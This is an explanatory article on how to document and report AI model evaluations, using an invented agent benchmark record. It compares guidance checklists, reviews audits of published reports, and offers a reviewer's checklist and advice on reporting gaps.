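| Tools | Shell and file editor, descriptions in annex B | Observed |
| Internet | Blocked, except for a package mirror frozen on 1 November | Observed |
| Scaffold | Open-source agent, commit 7d2e91c, with a 40-line patch in annex B | Observed |
| History | Above 180,000 tokens, the scaffold deletes the oldest tool outputs | Observed |
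| Environment | Container image c40a[…] | Observed |
| Tasks and grading | RepoRepair 1.2.0, all 120 tasks; a task counts as solved if the project's hidden tests pass | Observed |
| Tuning | Four system prompts tried on 15 other tasks, best one kept | Observed |
| Exposure in training | Whether the training data contained the published fixes | Unknown |
| Runs | Three, with one attempt per task in each; 6 attempts repeated after server errors | Observed |
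| Result | 66, 70 and 74 tasks solved, mean 58.3%, 95% interval for similar tasks 51% to 66% | Observed |
| Transcripts | Evaluator keeps all of them until 2031 | Observed |
| Stored checkpoint | Developer will keep ex2-0918 until 2031 and allow one rerun | Stated |
| Interests | Developer gave $5,000 of free usage and had no right to block publication | Observed |

The record marks 21 of its 31 entries as observed by the evaluator, six as stated by the developer and four as unknown. These marks show where the evidence is weak. Anyone with the annexes can rebuild the scaffold, the tools and the environment, but must rely on the developer's signed statement for the identity of the weights. The returned model name is marked as observed, but the evaluator observed only text from the provider's server.

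Of the four unknowns, the hidden prompt and the default temperature matter little here, because customers of the public service presumably get the same ones. They would matter more to someone trying to match the score on another platform. Possible exposure to the published fixes in training is more serious, because a model that had memorized them would do worse on new bugs.

### What a one-line claim leaves out

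A company could turn this test into a typical launch-day sentence: "Example Model 2 fixes 62% of real-world bugs, ahead of Rival Model at 57%." Every number in it could be accurate, but a reader can't tell:

- that the "real-world bugs" are 120 bugs in Python projects
- that 62% is the best of three runs, and that their mean is 58%
- that the interval for similar tasks includes 57%, so the lead may be luck
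- which release the evaluator tested, when, and in what number format
- whether the safeguards were on, and how many answers were refusals
- which scaffold and tools the model had, and that 23 attempts ended at the token limit
- who tested Rival Model, and whether it had the same scaffold and limits

A benchmark's name can be ambiguous. In *Evaluation Cards*, Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) trace the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH to the accuracy that Artificial Analysis reported on MATH-500, which is only part of the MATH benchmark. They also note that sources refer to one model as gpt-4, gpt-4-0613 and OpenAI GPT-4, so matching up two scores can take some work.

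A longer sentence would fix most of this: "With our scaffold and a limit of 2 million tokens, example-model-2-2026-09-18 solved 58% of RepoRepair's 120 tasks at high effort (mean of three runs, 3–7 November 2026, 95% interval 51–66%)." That sentence can then link to the full record.

### What the guidance requires

Three documents give specific advice on what to report. McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies and elsewhere. It covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities, though they expect it to extend easily to areas such as cybersecurity. For each of its 28 criteria, a report earns half a point for meeting the minimum version and a full point for meeting the fuller one. The July 2026 best-practice guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is for outside evaluators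 who run automated tests. *Frontier Lag*, by Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), includes VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist for academic papers that test a named model on a practical task.

| Detail | STREAM, minimum | STREAM, full credit | International Network | VERSIO-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Versions tested, and whether any is the deployed one | If none is, an estimate of the difference in capability | Version, provider and known serving details | Exact identifier, provider and means of access |
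| Date of test | No item | No item | Timestamps in the logs | Date or range of dates |
| Safeguards | Which were active, and whether testers tried to bypass them | How hard they tried, or why they didn't | On or off, with the reason, and any jailbreaks used | No item |
| Prompts | Brief description | How testers designed them, with examples if possible | Templates, and every change made while tuning | Prompting strategy |
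| Sampling | Strategy, such as best of several answers | Parameters such as temperature | Temperature, top-p and top-k, with reasons | Parameters, and runs per question |
| Effort and limits | No item | Maximum time or tokens | Reasoning effort | Whether reasoning was on, and its effort or budget |
| Tools and scaffold | Whether the model had any; for agents, an outline of both and of the environment | The same in a high degree of detail | Agents are outside the guide's scope | Tools, retrieval and agent framework |
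| Repetition | A measure of uncertainty | Number of runs | Number of trials, and uncertainty | Runs per question |
| Logs and code | No item | No item | Full logs, including the grader's, and the code's commit identifier | No item |

STREAM's minimum and full-credit levels differ a good deal for an agent. A developer could meet the elicitation minimum for the invented test with "we gave the model a shell and a file editor in an open-source scaffold, with a short prompt and one attempt per task." Full credit would also require reporting the 2-million-token limit, the sampling parameters and how the evaluator chose the prompt. Readers need those details to judge whether a failure came from the model or the setup, so meeting the minimum isn't enough to support a claim that a model can't do something.

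STREAM also gives credit only for what appears in the report itself, so a developer gets none for a human baseline described only in the benchmark's original paper. The rule makes sense for configuration too, because a link to a scaffold's home page leads to the newest version, which may not be the one tested.

The VERSIO-AI checklist has an unresolved inconsistency. Gringras and Salahshoor propose that journals reject a paper outright if it omits any of three items: the exact model, whether reasoning was on, and whether the claim concerns the best AI available, a deployed product or one tier of model. The checklist's separate specification instead bases its rule on the exact model and the date. A paper with no test date could therefore pass under the first rule.

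The other two documents are harder to turn into a list of fields. The US standards institute, NIST, announced its draft, NIST AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on January 30, 2026, and took comments until March 31. The draft's practices are voluntary, and the last of its three parts covers analysing and reporting results. NIST doesn't appear to have issued a final version, and the International Network's July guide still links to the draft for further detail.

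According to the International Network's summary, Appendix 3 of the safety chapter in the EU's Code of Practice requires model evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility, internal validity (the test measures what it should) and external validity (the result carries over to real conditions). A developer would probably need something like the record above to demonstrate reproducibility, although the public might never see it.

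An evaluator testing an agent would do best to combine the three lists, taking the elicitation details from STREAM, the dates from VERSIO-AI, and the logs and commit identifier from the International Network. None of the items in the table records which entries the evaluator observed and which came from the developer. This distinction is worth adding, because otherwise a "model version" that the evaluator copied from a provider's web page looks verified.

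### How published reports measure up

Three studies have compared published results with lists of this kind, each looking at a different sort of publication.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) assesses three developers' reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two analysts independently scored the report against STREAM. The team then settled disagreements together and sent its judgments to the companies for comment. The best reporting from all three combined covers 16 of 23 criteria in full or in part, but the reporting on individual tests was much less complete. The o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another, and the Gemini report never met more than 5 of 19. No report gave full details of how the developer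 had elicited the model's performance.

One of their examples shows how an omitted detail can hide a difference between models. On a virology test, OpenAI reported 59% for both o3 and its predecessor o1, using questions with a single correct answer. When the test's makers required the models to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The o3 report mentioned the single-answer format, but not that it departed from the method the makers later recommended or that it could hide an improvement.

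The study is small, and its authors chose these reports because they were among the most detailed, so typical reports were probably worse. STREAM appeared after all three reports, so the developers couldn't have followed it. The study's three authors also helped write STREAM. The study describes reporting in 2025, and some later system cards may be fuller.

Ghosh and colleagues looked at far more results in much less depth. They gathered about 102,000 scores from leaderboards, evaluation software and community contributions, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Grouping the scores by model, benchmark and metric gave 50,461 entries, and 96.5% of these lacked at least one field from a minimal set. The set consists of the temperature and the maximum number of tokens, plus the scaffold, evaluation plan and evaluation limits for agents. The token maximum was missing from 95.6% of entries,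 the temperature from 93.9%, and the evaluation plan and limits from every agent entry.

They also found 180 combinations of model and benchmark that both the developer and an outside party had reported. On average, the outside reports included 16.6% of the basic fields and the developers' reports included 0.0%. This comparison is better than the overall figure because it covers the same models and tasks on both sides.

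These figures describe a database, so a field may be blank because a detail in the original report, such as a temperature given in a PDF, was never copied into the collection. It may also be blank because the developer tested a reasoning model that doesn't accept a temperature setting. The collection overrepresents English-language benchmarks and the largest models. Even a complete entry might not be enough to repeat a test, because the minimal set leaves out the random seed and the hardware.

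*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes attaching a metric and a prompting method to every score, and includes sample cards filled in from published information. On the card for Qwen3-4B-Base, six of the 11 capability scores have no metric.

Gringras and Salahshoor searched a database for academic papers published from January 2022 to April 2026, used an AI model to pick out 18,574 that evaluated language models, and obtained the full text of about a quarter of them. Only 877 of 4,757 papers (18.4%) stated when the evaluation took place. Of the 524 that tested a model with a reasoning setting, 111 (21.2%) stated whether that setting was on. Just 1.2% disclosed every setting that applied to their model, though the share rose from 0.6% for papers published in 2023 to 3.0% for 2026.

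An AI model also extracted these details, and two people checked its judgments on a sample of papers. Half of the full texts were medical, and 28% of those gave a date, compared with about 9% of the rest and 5% of coding papers. The overall figure of 18.4% therefore probably overstates how often the literature as a whole gives a date. Gringras and Salahshoor cite a narrower study of 159 medical papers in leading journals, where 51% gave the date and 97% the model version, which suggests that stricter journals get better reporting.

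Missing test dates, which authors could easily have reported, made the audit less certain. Gringras and Salahshoor measured how far each tested model was behind the best available AI, in points on an index that combines many benchmarks. When a paper gave no test date, they assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication, which gave a median gap of 10.5 points. Assuming no delay raised the median to 14.8, and assuming a year lowered it to 3.8.

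### Secrecy, misuse and cost

Developers may regard a system prompt, a number format or their serving software as a trade secret, and outside evaluators may have signed agreements not to disclose them. Such details usually go in a confidential annex. The public record keeps every row, but some entries read only "withheld, annex C". *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by members of the International Network (AAIMES), describes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and developers, who may need the most detailed findings to fix their models.

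An annex that only the developer and its contractor have read doesn't reassure anyone else. Under STREAM, a developer can withhold sensitive details without losing credit if it shares them with an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party makes a statement for the report. The statement should be specific, such as "We read the full system prompt and the tuning logs in annex C, and they match the public summary", rather than "we reviewed the evaluation". Even a specific statement covers only what the independent party saw, so the annex should include the transcripts.

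The second objection is that details could help people misuse a model. This is a good reason to withhold jailbreak prompts, weapons questions and perhaps a scaffold built for hacking, but not most of the record. The temperature, date and commit identifier, for example, would not help anyone build a weapon. If test questions are published, developers may also later train on them, deliberately or not. The AAIMES post recommends describing how the evaluator built and checked the test set, possibly with synthetic examples, and keeping a large part of the set private.

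The sensitive details often show how hard the evaluator tried. A reader who can't see the jailbreaks can't judge whether a low score means strong safeguards or weak attacks. A report can still give the number of techniques and the hours spent on them, as STREAM's sample text does with 47 jailbreaks and 240 hours. Judging the quality of the jailbreaks requires an independent expert who has seen them.

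A hash can commit the evaluator to a withheld prompt without revealing it. Weights are too long to guess, but a prompt may be a single sentence. If an outsider suspects that it is one of a million likely wordings, a laptop can hash them all in about a second and look for a match. The evaluator can prevent this by adding a salt, which is a long random number, to the front of the prompt before hashing:

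published value = SHA-256(salt followed by prompt)

The salt and the prompt both go into the annex. If a dispute arises, the evaluator hands over both, and anyone can recompute the hash. A salt of 128 random bits has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, so a machine that tried a trillion a second would need about 10^19 years to try them all. Each prompt needs its own salt, because revealing a shared one would let others test guesses at the remaining prompts. The hash proves that the wording hasn't changed since publication, but only the transcripts can show that the evaluator used that wording. Gringras and Salahshoor list SHA-256 hashes for two of the prompts they used to extract data. They offer the prompts on request, so they didn't need a salt.

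The third objection is the work involved. Evaluators work to tight deadlines, and Ghosh and colleagues argue that forms people must fill in by hand duplicate effort and have seldom been widely adopted. Some of the work is small, though. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that their three essential items can be reported in about two sentences, and McCaslin and colleagues found that a few sentences were enough for many of their criteria. When several tests share the same settings, developers can also describe those settings just once.

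Software can do much of the rest. The International Network recommends evaluation frameworks such as Inspect and Moonshot, which log results in a standard way. In the invented record, logging software could fill in about half of the rows, including the model names, dates, prompts, limits and each run's results. It can't fill in the provider's number format or the reason for choosing a prompt. Evaluators should also check whether the software logs default settings as well as changed ones, because reports usually omit the defaults.

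The International Network leaves open what evaluators with few resources should prioritize. It makes sense to start by saving what nobody can recover later: the transcripts with their times and returned model names, the exact prompts, and the scaffold's commit identifier. The developer's signed statement comes next, since it is harder to get once the developer retires the model. An evaluator can still describe the tools or calculate an interval from the saved files years later.

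### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer can work through these questions in order and stop when an answer rules out the claim.

1. What claim is the score supposed to support, and is this the version of the model that the claim requires?
2. Does the report give an exact model name, the platform and the dates? If it gives only a family name, the result belongs to some unidentified member of that family.
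3. What ties the name to particular weights: a hash the evaluator computed, a signed statement, or only the provider's label?
4. Did the evaluator check the endpoint before the test and again at the end, with enough tasks to notice a change that would matter?
5. Are the prompts, the reasoning effort and the sampling settings there, including those left at their defaults?
6. Could someone else rebuild the scaffold and tools? How many attempts ended at a limit?
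7. Were the safeguards on, and how many failures were refusals?
8. How many runs were there, and is the score a mean, a best run or the best of several attempts? Is the claimed difference larger than the spread?
9. Did the evaluator tune the prompt on separate tasks, and put similar work into every model in the comparison?
10. Does the record describe the comparison models as fully as the main one?
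11. Who holds the transcripts and any confidential annex, and has anyone independent read them?
12. Who paid for the test, and could the developer have changed or blocked the report?
13. For each gap, does the report explain how it could affect the result?

The launch-day sentence about Example Model 2 fails the second question. Even with the date and exact name, it would fail the eighth, because the 5-point lead is well within the uncertainty.

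Some omissions matter only for certain claims. A missing reasoning-effort level invalidates a comparison between two models with similar scores, but may not matter if a model scores 5% where the claim requires 80%. Not knowing which safeguards were active is acceptable in a test of ordinary use through the public service, but a claim that the model lacks a dangerous ability can't be supported without that information, because a filter might have caused the low score.

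McCaslin and colleagues warn that a report can meet their standard even if the evaluation it describes is badly flawed. A reviewer who finds every field filled in still has to judge whether the tasks measure the right thing and whether the evaluator tried hard enough.

### Reporting a gap as a deviation

An evaluator can report a gap as a GLP study director would, in a few lines. Each entry should give what is missing, why, how it could change the result, and what the evaluator still claims. For the invented test, three of the entries might be:

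> The developer declined to name its hardware and inference software, so repeating the evaluation on another platform may give different results. Our result still describes what the developer's customers received from 3 to 7 November.

> Server errors ended six attempts, which we repeated. If we had counted all six as failures, the mean would have fallen from 58.3% to no lower than 56.7%.

> We don't know whether the training data contained the published fixes, which could have raised the score. We make no claim about bugs reported after the model's training.

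The second entry is the strongest because it puts a limit on the effect. The six reruns out of 360 attempts could change the score by at most 1.7 percentage points, which doesn't matter to a claim of "more than half". The third gap has no such limit, so the evaluator narrowed the claim instead. A sentence such as "some configuration details were unavailable" neither limits the effect nor narrows the claim.

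Gringras and Salahshoor's own paper includes a good example. They had planned for an independent third person to settle disagreements between the two coders, but an AI model did it instead, directed by one of the coders. They report this change and how much it could have affected one of their main results, the share of abstracts that draw conclusions about AI in general. They estimate the share at 52.5%. It would be 50.2% using only one coder's labels and 58.6% using only the other's. Readers who distrust the AI model's decisions can therefore see that the share is above half with either coder's labels.

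Evaluators sometimes learn a missing detail after publication, such as when a developer confirms which checkpoint it served. They should add the detail with its date and keep the old entry visible, because other people may have relied on it. Dhar and colleagues recommend that reports also name the team responsible and link to a form for challenging a claim, with published deadlines for a response. In the case of the invented record, a reader who works on the provider's serving software could use the form to point out that the number format was wrong.
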